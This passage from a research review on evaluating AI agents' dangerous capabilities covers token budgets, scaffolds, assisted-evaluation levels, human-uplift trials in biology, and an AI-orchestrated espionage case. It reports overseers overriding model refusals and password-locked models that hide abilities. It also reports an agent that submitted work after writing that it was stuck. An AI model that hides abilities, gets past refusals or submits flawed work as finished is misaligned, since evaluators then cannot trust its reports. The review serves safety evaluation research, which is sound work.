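On HealthBench, the more interesting exception, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same budget over ten separate runs, the chance of at least one answer above the median score rose from 50% to 78%. The models could often give a better answer than a single long run produced, which suggests that a lack of medical knowledge alone doesn't explain why the larger budget helped so little. A person would still have to recognise which of the ten answers was best.

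Some agents benefit little from a larger budget. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes a model that regularly reached its token limit but scored almost no better on Cybench with a much higher limit. Running out of tokens is therefore weak evidence that an agent failed for lack of them.

A larger budget can also help the same model more on some tasks than on others. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) found that DeepSeek v4 Flash had solved 76.1% of Cybench challenges by the time it had spent $0.80 per attempt, and 86.4% by $2.10. On a set of investigations into past cyberattacks, doubling the budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0% to 73.9%, although it made 11% more tool calls. Kassianik and colleagues attribute success on the investigations more to disciplined use of tools than to long reasoning.

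A Cybench score without a stated budget, as Mayoral-Vilches puts it, "measures the budget as much as the model".

### Different scaffolds for the same model

Scaffolds sometimes matter as much as budgets. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of assistant tasks that involve browsing, reading files and reasoning. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's scores in its best and worst scaffolds differed by 28 percentage points, while GPT-5.5's differed by only 6. Opus 4.7 also gained more from a better scaffold on these tasks than the smaller Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

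The 28-point figure leaves out attempts that a software fault disrupted, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. The simplest scaffold also used different tools, so its poor result may not be due to its structure. Starace cites a larger gap from earlier research, in which stronger elicitation raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a software benchmark from 33% to 62.2%.

Other comparisons found little difference. METR (2026) tested whether Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's scaffolds for their own models, give longer time horizons than METR's general scaffolds. Claude Code beat METR's scaffold in 50.7% of statistical resamples with Opus 4.5, and Codex did so in 14.5% with GPT-5. Quadrupling the budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code to 32 million tokens barely changed the model's time horizon.

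METR notes that people usually check an agent's work when they use these scaffolds. GPT-5 in Codex often ended its runs by offering further help, although there was no user. A scaffold designed for use with a person may therefore lose some of its advantage when tested without one.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that pass rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds running the same model, but some scaffolds used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Under a tight budget, the scaffolds that use more tokens could easily solve fewer tasks.

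These results make it hard to predict how much an untested scaffold would improve a model's performance. A small gain for one model on software tasks is not a good reason to expect a small gain for another model on attacks or biology.

### What each upgrade replaces

An upgrade that raises an agent's score gives a clue about why it failed before, especially when the evaluator changes one thing at a time. *Where Should a Stuck Agent Spend Its Next Tokens?* (2026) describes such a design. Before making one revision, a failed agent gets one of extra planning time, a specification of what its work should do, or a report from running the work. If only the report helps, the agent probably had the necessary knowledge but could not see its mistake.

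The table lists common upgrades, and who could have supplied the same help during the original run.

| Upgrade | What it makes up for | Who could have supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Working software and a fixed command format | Tool errors | Someone who can install software and pass on error messages |
| A record outside the context window | Lost context | Anyone who takes notes |
| A separate checker | Slips that the agent missed | Anyone, if the instructions reveal the slip; otherwise someone who knows the subject |
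| More tokens | Work that stopped too early | Anyone who can pay for them and tell the agent to continue |
| More attempts | Bad luck | Anyone, if success is easy to recognise |
| Facts about the task | Missing knowledge | Someone who knows those facts |

*LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scaffold that combines external memory with checking. A manager keeps a record of verified progress and sets one subtask at a time. An executor does the subtask with a fresh context, and an auditor inspects the result but cannot change it. Qwen 3.7-Plus fills all three roles.

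The new scaffold raised Qwen's pass rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of computer tasks that mix graphical programs with typed commands. In one task, the original agent noticed that a dialog box was not responding but kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. The new scaffold's manager recorded the failed attempt and directed later executors to the evidence still missing. A person with no special knowledge could have told the original agent to give up on the dialog box.

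Ma and colleagues argue that auditing can reveal a wrong result but cannot supply an ability the model lacks. If so, most of the gain came from repairing poor execution. But the new scaffold used 2.3 times as many tokens on WeaveBench, so a larger budget may explain some of the gain there. A larger budget cannot explain the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the pass rate rose from 69.7% to 77.2% with 24% fewer tokens.

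Repeated attempts help much more when the agent learns whether an answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that further submissions added 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Even the lower figure overstates what a real user would gain, because it counts a run as successful if any of its answers was correct.

A person chatting with a model can stand in for a notebook more easily than for a debugger. GPT-4 Turbo needed to see what its inputs did to a program. A person could have run those inputs and pasted back the output, but only someone comfortable with programming tools could have done much more. The gain from Naptime therefore shows that the original test underestimated the model, but not that a complete beginner could have obtained the same result in a chat.

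### Task knowledge and overfitting

A scaffold can add knowledge as well as remove obstacles, and the higher score then partly reflects the developer's knowledge. Palisade installed a program that people commonly use for the cryptography challenges in such competitions, but this probably explains little of its result, since the agent solved 78 challenges without any of the added packages. The effect can be much larger, as in *Incalmo*, where specialised attack software let even small models succeed.

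A hint in the prompt can be harder to judge. The original buffer overflow prompt did not mention that the program contained a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence telling the model to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score over twenty attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. The sentence gave the model useful information, but an attacker would already know the goal and would include it in the prompt.

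METR's elicitation guidelines offer a reasonable way to decide which failures count as real. An evaluator may add facts that would help on all tasks, such as the date or how the tools work. If the agent fails because it lacks a fact specific to one task, the failure is real. A person who knows that fact could still supply it, but the score would then depend partly on that person's knowledge.

Tuning can also fit the scaffold to the tasks in a test. Palisade's developers read the logs and improved the agent on the same challenges they used to score it, so some of its gain might not carry over to new ones. Choosing the best of several scaffolds also inflates the score. Suppose ten scaffolds all have a true success rate of 50%, and an evaluator tries each once on 50 tasks. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 61% on average, a gain of 11 percentage points from luck.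 Running the winner on new tasks would remove this false gain. METR treats it as a warning sign when an agent scores much higher on the practice tasks than on the test set.

Contamination is less of a problem when the same model is retested, because whatever it had memorised was available to it both times. More attempts might still give it more chances to submit a remembered answer. Turtayev and colleagues checked for this by asking their agent to give flags without solving the challenges, and it produced nine correct ones. Seven of these took one or two turns, which suggests that the challenges were easy. Even if the model had memorised all nine, they could not account for most of GPT-4o's gain of 36.

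### When an evaluator can stop

Agents that know a subject fail less often when elicitation is good, so a failure that remains after elicitation improves is stronger evidence that the model lacks the knowledge. More testing can therefore be informative even if, as a developer might object, no finite amount would satisfy someone who always imagines a better scaffold.

One sign that an evaluator can stop adding tokens is a flat curve. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a score is still rising at the token limit from its last doubling:

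g = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀(2)

The unit of g is percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and they describe remaining growth as weak if g is below 1. This standard is strict because a couple of late successes are enough to exceed it. AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks had five runs each, 355 in all. One success in the second half of the budget gives a g of 0.9, and two give 1.9, which counts as continued growth.

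A flat curve does not justify stopping all elicitation, because time limits or a poor scaffold can also cause one. Both Sonnet 4.5 and the newer Mythos Preview plateaued on The Last Ones. McFadyen and colleagues think Sonnet 4.5 plateaued because it had probably reached the limit of its ability, and Mythos Preview because it was already completing most of the steps.

METR recommends that evaluators stop practising once they have dealt with every easily fixable failure and all the other major types. They may also stop after addressing the five most important causes, even if new types of failure keep appearing. That is sensible when time is short, but more work would probably raise the score further in that case, so METR also relies on a safety margin.

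It also suggests two checks on the evaluators. Another team can try to improve the score substantially, or the evaluators can practise on a "password-locked" model, which hides an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If their methods cannot bring out an ability they know is there, their failure to find one in another model is only weak evidence that it is absent.

An evaluator who wants to argue that an agent cannot do a harmful task alone could reasonably stop under these conditions:

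- More tokens, more attempts and at least one substantially different scaffold no longer raise the score by much.
- Someone has read the remaining failures and found none with an easy fix.
- The budget at least matches what the attacker in the risk model could afford.
- A second team, or a test with a known hidden ability, has confirmed that the elicitation works.

METR designed the tasks in its *DeepSeek-V3 Evaluation Results* (2025) to be easier than real autonomous cybercrime or self-replication, so that failure would be a good sign that a model lacks those capabilities. If an agent still fails easy tasks after careful elicitation, a slightly better scaffold is unlikely to make it dangerous. Before elicitation, however, METR treats low scores on easy tasks in its guidelines as a sign that something may be wrong with the set-up.

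These conditions apply to an agent working alone. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes trials on long, real-world projects, which often let a person step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the skill being tested. An agent that has stopped improving when working alone may still succeed with such help, which the software upgrades in the test may not have reproduced.

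An evaluator that runs out of time, as METR did with o1-preview, should report its result as a lower bound and include the scaffold, tools, token limit and number of attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that without those details, a claim about a model is really a claim about a testing configuration.

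## Counting the human help an agent needs

An evaluator can measure how far an agent is from finishing a task by how much human help it needs. The agent first works alone. If it fails, the evaluator allows a little help, then more, until the agent passes, and reports the least help that was enough. An agent that needs someone to type "continue" twice is more useful to a novice than one that needs a specialist to choose its method, even if both fail every run without help.

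### Assisted evaluation, round by round

Feng and colleagues, who grade agents by the role of the user, call this procedure an assisted evaluation. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks and a passing score, T. A standby user, who can be a person or another AI system, helps when the agent asks and keeps a log of the help. The user's role grows from one round to the next:

1. As an observer, the user gives no help.
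2. As an approver, the user accepts or rejects proposed actions and supplies things like passwords.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback, preferences and general direction, but can't take over the work.
4. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and does some of the work.
5. As an operator, the user runs the project and the agent assists on request.

The evaluator stops at the first round in which the agent reaches T, and uses the log to determine which role the user actually played. An agent that needs an operator must attempt all the tasks five times. To save money, Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the role where the evaluator expects the agent to pass, then trying less help if it passes and more if it fails. They offer the procedure as an early idea and report no results from it.

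The five roles describe who is in charge, not how much the user knows. A consultant might tell the seedling agent to keep going or tell it that the trays matter. An evaluator who cares about uplift therefore has to record what the help contained.

### What to count

The simplest way to measure human help is to count interventions, which are single acts of help during a run. *APT-Agent* (2026) compares an autonomous hacking agent with PentestGPT, an older system that works with a person, and treats any PentestGPT run with more than three interventions as a failure. PentestGPT succeeded in 18.57% of runs under this rule. The weakness of such a rule is that it counts three expert instructions as less help than four confirmations.

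For laboratory agents, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, propose a human-intervention rate:

R = mandatory human gates / consequential decisions

A mandatory gate is a point where the work can't ordinarily continue without a person. Monitoring, emergency stops and constraints set at the start don't count. If an agent makes 40 consequential decisions and a person has to sign off on four of them, R is 10%.

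This rate measures how much human approval a workflow requires, which may be far more than the agent needs. AutoLabs, a system that writes and corrects laboratory procedures, requires a person to verify each procedure before execution, whether or not it contains a mistake. For judging risk, it would be more useful to know how many approval steps led the person to change something.

The helper's time also matters, because a person who types "continue" twice may have watched the agent for hours. *PentestAgent* (2024) reports that gathering information about a target took 1,199 seconds with PentestGPT and 220 seconds with an autonomous agent, and attributes PentestGPT's slower performance to human involvement. Elapsed time includes the machine's work as well as the person's, so an evaluator should time the person's watching, thinking and typing separately.

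The information a helper gives an agent can be measured in bits. If an agent is choosing among eight equally plausible methods, naming the right one gives it log₂(8) = 3 bits, and ruling out one wrong method gives log₂(8/7), or about 0.2 bits. Real tasks rarely come with a list of options, so in practice an evaluator would record the exact words of each intervention and ask experts how much they reveal.

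For uplift, the most important thing to record is the subject knowledge that the help required, since this determines who could have given it.

### A scale of interventions

The scale below runs from no help to doing the work, with examples from the seedling task.

| Level | Kind of help | Example | Who could give it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | | |
| 1 | Encouragement or approval | "Continue" | Anyone |
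| 2 | General request to check | "Check your work before you submit it" | Anyone |
| 3 | Pointing out a visible error | "The output lists 40 seedlings, but there should be 240" | A careful reader |
| 4 | Hint about the method | "Seedlings on the same tray are not independent" | Someone who knows statistics |
| 5 | Doing the step | Writing the code for the mixed-effects model | Someone who can do the analysis |

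The agent that overwrote its table would probably pass at level 3, and perhaps at level 2. The agent that treated all 240 seedlings as independent would need level 4.

More hands-on help usually takes more knowledge, but not always. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025) describes a competition in which Claude got stuck on an animation of fish swimming across the terminal, which a person can stop with one keystroke. That is level 5 help, but it requires no knowledge of cybersecurity. Giving an approval can take expertise if the helper is expected to reject bad proposals. The log should therefore record the level of help separately from the subject knowledge it required.

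### Two agents with the same score alone

Suppose that agents A and B attempt a new task and that, as before, only A knows the subject. A has a 60% chance of stopping too early at each of two points, and if it gets past both, it succeeds 90% of the time. B never stops early, but it chooses the right method only 15% of the time. It succeeds 95% of the time with the right method and never with the wrong one. A helper who may point out visible errors prevents half of the remaining failures that come from slips.

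| Help permitted | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 14% |
| One "continue" | 58% | 14% |
| Two "continues" | 90% | 14% |
| The same, and visible errors pointed out | 95% | 15% |
| The same, and a hint about the method | 95% | 98% |

On a graph, A's curve would rise steeply at first and then flatten, while B's would stay flat until the expert's hint. With T at 80%, A needs at least two content-free prompts, and B needs at least a hint about the method. With T at 50%, A needs only one prompt. The whole curve is more informative than the minimum help, because the minimum depends on where the evaluator sets T.

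### Overseers in METR's 2023 tests

Even runs that evaluators call autonomous can include human help. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude for METR, which was then called ARC Evals. The 12 tasks related to an agent's ability to acquire resources and copy itself, and each agent attempted each task once, for 48 runs. Overseers generally gave no assistance, but they did intervene for three main reasons:

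- They overrode refusals. In one run of a phishing task, whose target had consented, this happened ten times, or for about 6% of the agent's actions.
- They worked around a faulty browsing tool. In one case, an overseer scrolled a page so that the agent could type into a field, and the agent still failed the task.
- They simulated the results of actions that would have affected the outside world, for example by answering the agent's emails as the target.

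The only other intervention was to end a browsing session that had run into a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated programs.

Overseers had to start with the smallest edit that might overcome a refusal, and could not add anything helpful, such as a suggestion for the next step. This rule kept the help at about level 1. Even with this help, the agents completed only the easiest tasks, so refusals were clearly not the only thing holding them back. Following this rule is good practice in any assisted test. It is also good practice to publish the number of interventions, because a reader who sees the word "autonomous" will probably assume there were none.

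### Agents that do not ask

In Feng and colleagues' procedure, the user helps when the agent asks, so an agent that never asks could fail even with an expert available. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, measured how often this happens on 300 harmless tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing database queries. They removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each task. For example, a task might be to find "quick" pit stops in motor racing, with no definition of how short a quick stop is.

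The agent could question a simulated person, played by a language model that gave the missing information only if the agent asked about it specifically. A task counted as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Queries solved with all information supplied | 90.7% | 86.0% |
| Queries solved when the agent had to ask | 39.3% | 17.3% |
| Missing items it asked about (queries) | 61.2% | 22.7% |
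| Software tasks solved with all information supplied | 69.1% | 67.3% |
| Software tasks solved when the agent had to ask | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Missing items it asked about (software) | 34.6% | 27.0% |

The drop is so large partly because an agent has to find every gap. If it has an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four missing items, it will ask about all four in only 14% of attempts.

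An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, which would waste the helper's time. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine recall, the share of missing items the agent asked about, with precision, the share of its questions that were relevant:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that finds 80% of the gaps with 50 questions, of which 8% are relevant, scores only 14.5%.

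When they failed, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did. In 45% of its failures to follow the task's requirements, it wrote that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway. A person reading along could have stepped in when it wrote this.

The helper can't deal with all of this before the run, because the agent discovers some of what it doesn't know only after it starts working. When Opus 4.6 received only the description of a query task, without access to the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

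These failures reveal little about subject knowledge, because the missing details were mostly choices that only the person who set the task could make. Someone who wanted a harmful task done would know many such details and might supply them unasked. Evaluators should test agents both with a helper who only answers questions and with one who watches and volunteers help. If an agent scores much higher with the second helper, the first test understates how useful it could be, because the agent fails to ask for what it needs. That failure may be temporary, since Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions, and it solved more tasks as a result.

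### Assisted runs in cyberattack tests

Few published evaluations of harmful capabilities report assisted runs, and most that do are about cyberattacks. An early one, *AutoPenBench* (2024), found that an agent solved 21% of 33 hacking tasks alone and 64% with human help. On the tasks based on real-world vulnerabilities, its success rate rose from 9% to 73%.

In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI (2025) tested the models on two simulated networks, giving them only the goal, a rough plan, or part of the code needed for the attack. Neither model solved either network with the goal or the plan, even with 12 attempts, but both usually succeeded with the code. The plan helped them reach more intermediate milestones on the harder network. OpenAI also found that some older models didn't always read the code properly, so even level 5 help was not enough for them.

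Someone who can write the attack code needs the model less, so this result is more reassuring than a failed run alone. But OpenAI gave all the help at the start. A person who pointed out errors during the run might have got the models to complete the task with less help.

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a similar test on a university's live network. An agent called ARTEMIS, running GPT-5, had missed four vulnerabilities that human professionals found. The researchers then sent it back to look for each one, with five levels of hints and one attempt of up to two hours per level:

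| Vulnerability | High | Medium | Low | General information | Name of the machine only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email spoofing | Found | Found | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Database injection | Found | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Malicious script in a web page | Found | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Remote console | Missed | Found | Missed | Missed | Found |

The paper's text disagrees with its table about the remote console, and has the agent finding it with the medium and high hints.

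More help did not reliably lead to more success. With one attempt per level, this could easily be chance. An agent that succeeds half the time at each of two levels will succeed with less help and fail with more in a quarter of such comparisons.

The paper concludes that ARTEMIS was limited more by its ability to recognise vulnerabilities than by technical execution, which would be a lack of knowledge. But the researchers also suspect that the agent moved on once it had found another weakness on the same machine, and a level 1 prompt such as "keep looking" might have fixed that. They did not test such a prompt on its own at any of the five levels.

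By 2026, some agents needed hardly any help. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a set of capture-the-flag challenges from an earlier RAND study. People using 2025 chatbots in that study had almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, solved every challenge in under an hour. The researchers put no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity in their prompts and stepped in only to work around hung processes. Prompts in real attacks can be just as basic, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026).

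### How helpers distort the result

A helper who knows the answer can give it away without meaning to. Even "are you sure?" is informative if the helper says it only when the agent is wrong. An agent choosing among four possible answers could try each in turn until the helper stopped asking, and would appear to have needed only level 2 help. The evaluator can prevent this by using helpers who haven't seen the answer, or by sending general prompts at fixed times in every run, including runs that are going well.

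Helpers also differ in skill. In *PentestAgent*'s tests of PentestGPT, an undergraduate with little hacking experience helped on one set of targets, and a more experienced doctoral student helped on another. Any difference in PentestGPT's results between the two sets could therefore have been due to the targets or the students. Each helper should work on a random selection from the same tasks, with written rules on what help each level allows.

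The least help an agent needs is also hard to find, because the evaluator's search can err in either direction. A helper may give a hint about the method when asking the agent to check its work at the right moment would have been enough, so the least help found is only an upper limit on the least help needed. Luck can also make the estimate too low. An agent with a 20% chance of success at each of four low levels of help has a 59% chance of passing at least one of them in a single attempt per level. An evaluator who stopped after that pass would conclude that the agent needs very little help.

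Repeating each level reduces the influence of luck, but six levels with 20 runs each take 120 runs per task. Even then, 16 successes in 20 runs give a 95% interval of about 58% to 92% for the success rate. An evaluator could save runs by starting in the middle of the scale and moving up or down, but this works only if more help never makes the agent do worse. That may not hold, since users can introduce errors when the material is too complex for them, as Feng and colleagues point out.

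Simulated helpers are much cheaper than people, but they behave differently. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 language models, each playing a customer, with 451 real people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The models gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong than the people did.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. Compared with real people, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, so an evaluator can't just adjust scores by a fixed amount to correct for the difference.

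Both studies used harmless retail and service tasks, and a simulated novice in a harmful task might be even less realistic. Its questions and corrections could give the agent subject knowledge that a real novice would lack. A reasonable compromise is to use simulated helpers to find the approximate minimum level of help, then repeat the tests just above and below that level with real people.

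## Which weaknesses a human partner makes up for

A count of interventions shows how much help an agent needed, but not who could have given it. A person makes up for an agent's weakness by noticing it and quickly fixing it. How often this happens depends on the weakness and the person. This section considers two kinds of people who want the job done: a novice, who reads carefully but has no training in the subject, and an expert, who has that training.

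### Weaknesses that are easy to see

An agent that gives up usually says so, so anyone can notice and type "continue". But in AISI's hacking logs, older models often stopped again after the scaffold had told them to go on. A person can do somewhat better than an automatic message, for example by answering the agent's questions. Typing a reply takes seconds, but a partner who checks only every half hour loses about 15 minutes each time the agent stops.

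Malformed tool calls produce error messages that a novice can pass back to the model without understanding them. This happened in the laboratory trial where o4-mini-high programmed a robot, and an expert in biology would have added little there.

Anyone who scrolls through the log can see that an agent is stuck in a loop. A novice could help as the software manager helped the agent stuck on a frozen dialog box, but might also interrupt slow, sensible work, such as trying 50 settings in turn. An expert can tell a loop from sensible repetition and suggest something else to try.

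Lost context is harder to notice because the missing fact no longer appears in what the agent writes. In the invented temperature analysis, a novice who had read the history file might not have realised that the station's move mattered. The novice could still paste the whole file back in as a precaution, which is easy for one short file but impractical for a run of a thousand steps.

Missing access means that the agent lacks a password, a file or a detail that only the user knows. Whether a partner can fix this depends on what the partner has, and expertise in the subject makes little difference. Missing access can decide whether the agent succeeds. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that their reference models passed at most 5% of the time without the missing details. But the partner may not learn that anything is missing, because agents often fail to ask.

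### Weaknesses that look like finished work

When an agent submits unchecked output, a novice can ask it to check its work and can catch mistakes that contradict the instructions. An expert can also recognize implausible results. Both need more time to read the output as the agent produces more of it.

Poor long-range planning is hard to see from any single step. A novice can keep a list of goals and ask which are unfinished, but will usually miss a stage that was never on the list. An expert may spot the missing stage at the start, but drawing up a better plan can take hours, and an expert who does it has done much of the job.

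A confident false result may be harmless or ruinous, depending on how easily the partner can test it. The partner can check a password by trying it, but a novice can't tell a wrong DNA sequence from a right one and may find the error only after weeks of laboratory work.

It usually takes an expert to catch wrong technical reasoning. In interviews with 17 people who had asked chatbots about their health, *Understanding the concerns and choices of public when using large language models* (2024) found that those with medical knowledge were more likely to spot false statements. The sample is small and the accounts rely on memory, but the result is unsurprising.

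Finally, a software agent can't do laboratory work by hand, but a human partner can. A novice may lack the skill, and written instructions are a poor substitute for practice. An expert from the right field already has the skill.

The table summarises these judgements. D marks an entry supported by some data, from people or from software that gave the same kind of help, and A marks an entry that rests on argument. Some of the data come from the trials described below.

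| Weakness | Novice partner | Expert partner | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up | Notices, and repairs some cases (D) | Can also suggest another approach (A) | Seconds, plus watching (A) |
| Malformed tool calls | Passes on the error message (D) | Adds little (A) | Minutes (A) |
| Loops | Tells the agent to stop (D) | Can also name an alternative (A) | Minutes, plus watching (A) |
| Lost context | Restores a file, if aware that something is missing (A) | Knows which facts matter (A) | Grows with the length of the run (A) |
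| Missing access | Supplies what they have, if the agent asks (D) | The same (A) | Minutes (A) |
| Unchecked output | Catches visible slips (A) | Also catches implausible results (A) | Grows with the output (A) |
| Poor long-range planning | Keeps track of unfinished goals (A) | Spots a missing stage (A) | Hours (A) |
| Confident false results | Often misses them unless a simple test exists (D) | Can test them, at a cost (D) | Seconds to weeks, depending on the test (A) |
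| Wrong technical reasoning | Often misses it (D) | Catches more, but may underrate good advice (D) | Minutes to hours (A) |
| Missing hands-on skill | Learns some tasks, rarely the whole sequence (D) | Already has it (A) | Weeks for a novice (D) |

If the table is right, a novice who takes over the execution should get past the obstacles in the first few rows but get stuck on false results, wrong reasoning and a lack of laboratory skill.

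### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial in which people did all of the physical work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. Of these participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

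Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a statement of each goal, but no protocol. They had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether people completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed it. The difference was not statistically significant.

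The trial is weak evidence that models make no difference, because so few people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with models to the rate without them runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the rate by three quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. They estimate that, at the observed rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, the best estimate was that models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

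The results for separate tasks show more clearly where the weak point is. Participants got workable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. Of those with models, 68.8% succeeded at this task, compared with 55.3% of those without (P = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 steps across the four tasks after basic pipetting, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

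For DNA assembly, by contrast, the model had to analyse sequences and recommend specific fragments and chemicals, and it often got them wrong. Participants with models placed their first order for materials sooner than those without, but they ordered the right materials at about the same rate. The novices passed along false results that an expert might have caught.

Participants with access to models may also have failed to use them well. They sent 23 prompts a day on average, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, even though several tasks depended on judging how something looked. Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that some of what they lacked was easier to learn from watching than from reading. Between weeks two and eight, the group with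 models came to see them as less helpful, while the group without models came to think they would have helped more.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices lack the knowledge to recognise a wrong answer or to ask the right follow-up question. That fits the table, but the trial had no expert group, so it can't show how much better an expert would have done. It also can't show whether a participant's cells died because the instructions were wrong or because the participant followed them badly.

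The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants treat the tasks as separate exercises, which made the work easier than it would be for someone acting alone.

### Novices at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without models on tasks that involved no laboratory work. The 57 novices were given questions and computer tasks from eight biology-related test sets, with 1.5 to 13 hours for each task. Ten people without a science background answered written questions, alternating between using several models and using only the internet. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, typically did one long coding task each, with or without models.

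After adjustment for differences between tasks and people, the novices' accuracy was just over 17% with access to models and about 5% without, so it was about three and a half times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe the novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts with only the internet scored 22.2%. Novices with models also beat the experts on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, by 41.3% to 31.0%, but scored lower than them on molecular biology, by 25.3% to 32.5%. The novices had an advantage in these comparisons because they had up to 90 minutes per question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

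On many of the test sets, the models alone scored higher than novices who could consult them. Models alone scored 49.2% on the molecular biology questions, almost twice as much as novices with models. On LAB-Bench, a set of questions about practical biology research, models alone scored 60.5% and novices with models scored 42.2%.

The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found some of the exam's questions online, which makes that result less impressive.

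Refusals probably explain little of why someone with access to a good answer would submit a worse one, since 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. Most participants (83.1%) tried to verify what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This correlation may partly reflect that people defer more on questions that are easy for the models, but it still suggests that many novices rejected right answers because they couldn't tell them from wrong ones.

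Novices' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. When novices with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for novices without models.

Novices using models did about as well as agents working alone on one coding task, but worse on another. In designing DNA fragments, novices scored 77.8% with models and 16.7% without. The score with models is within the range of the agents that did the same ABC-Bench task alone. On the task about screening DNA orders, both groups of novices scored zero, while every agent that attempted it scored above zero. The two studies used different models and set-ups, and refusals may have affected the novices more. But an agent that runs its own code and reads the results may also be better at such a task than a novice who has to pass code and results back and forth.

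A partner can also introduce errors by describing the problem badly to the model. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 people to identify the condition in ten medical scenarios and decide what to do, using either a language model or other sources. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes misled participants. Bean and colleagues conclude that existing benchmarks and simulated users do not predict such problems.

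When a person took over the execution, the weak point became their interaction with the model. People left out facts the model needed, rejected good answers and accepted bad ones. In the laboratory, they also had to carry out the advice by hand.

### What the operators of an espionage campaign decided and checked

In a real case from 2025, skilled people divided the work with AI differently. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company links to the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort.

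People chose the targets and decided whether to move from gathering information to an attack, whether to use stolen passwords, and what data to take. In a shorter account of the same case, Anthropic estimates that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the model worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to 20 minutes. At matching ends of those ranges, the operator worked about 3 to 6% as long as the model.

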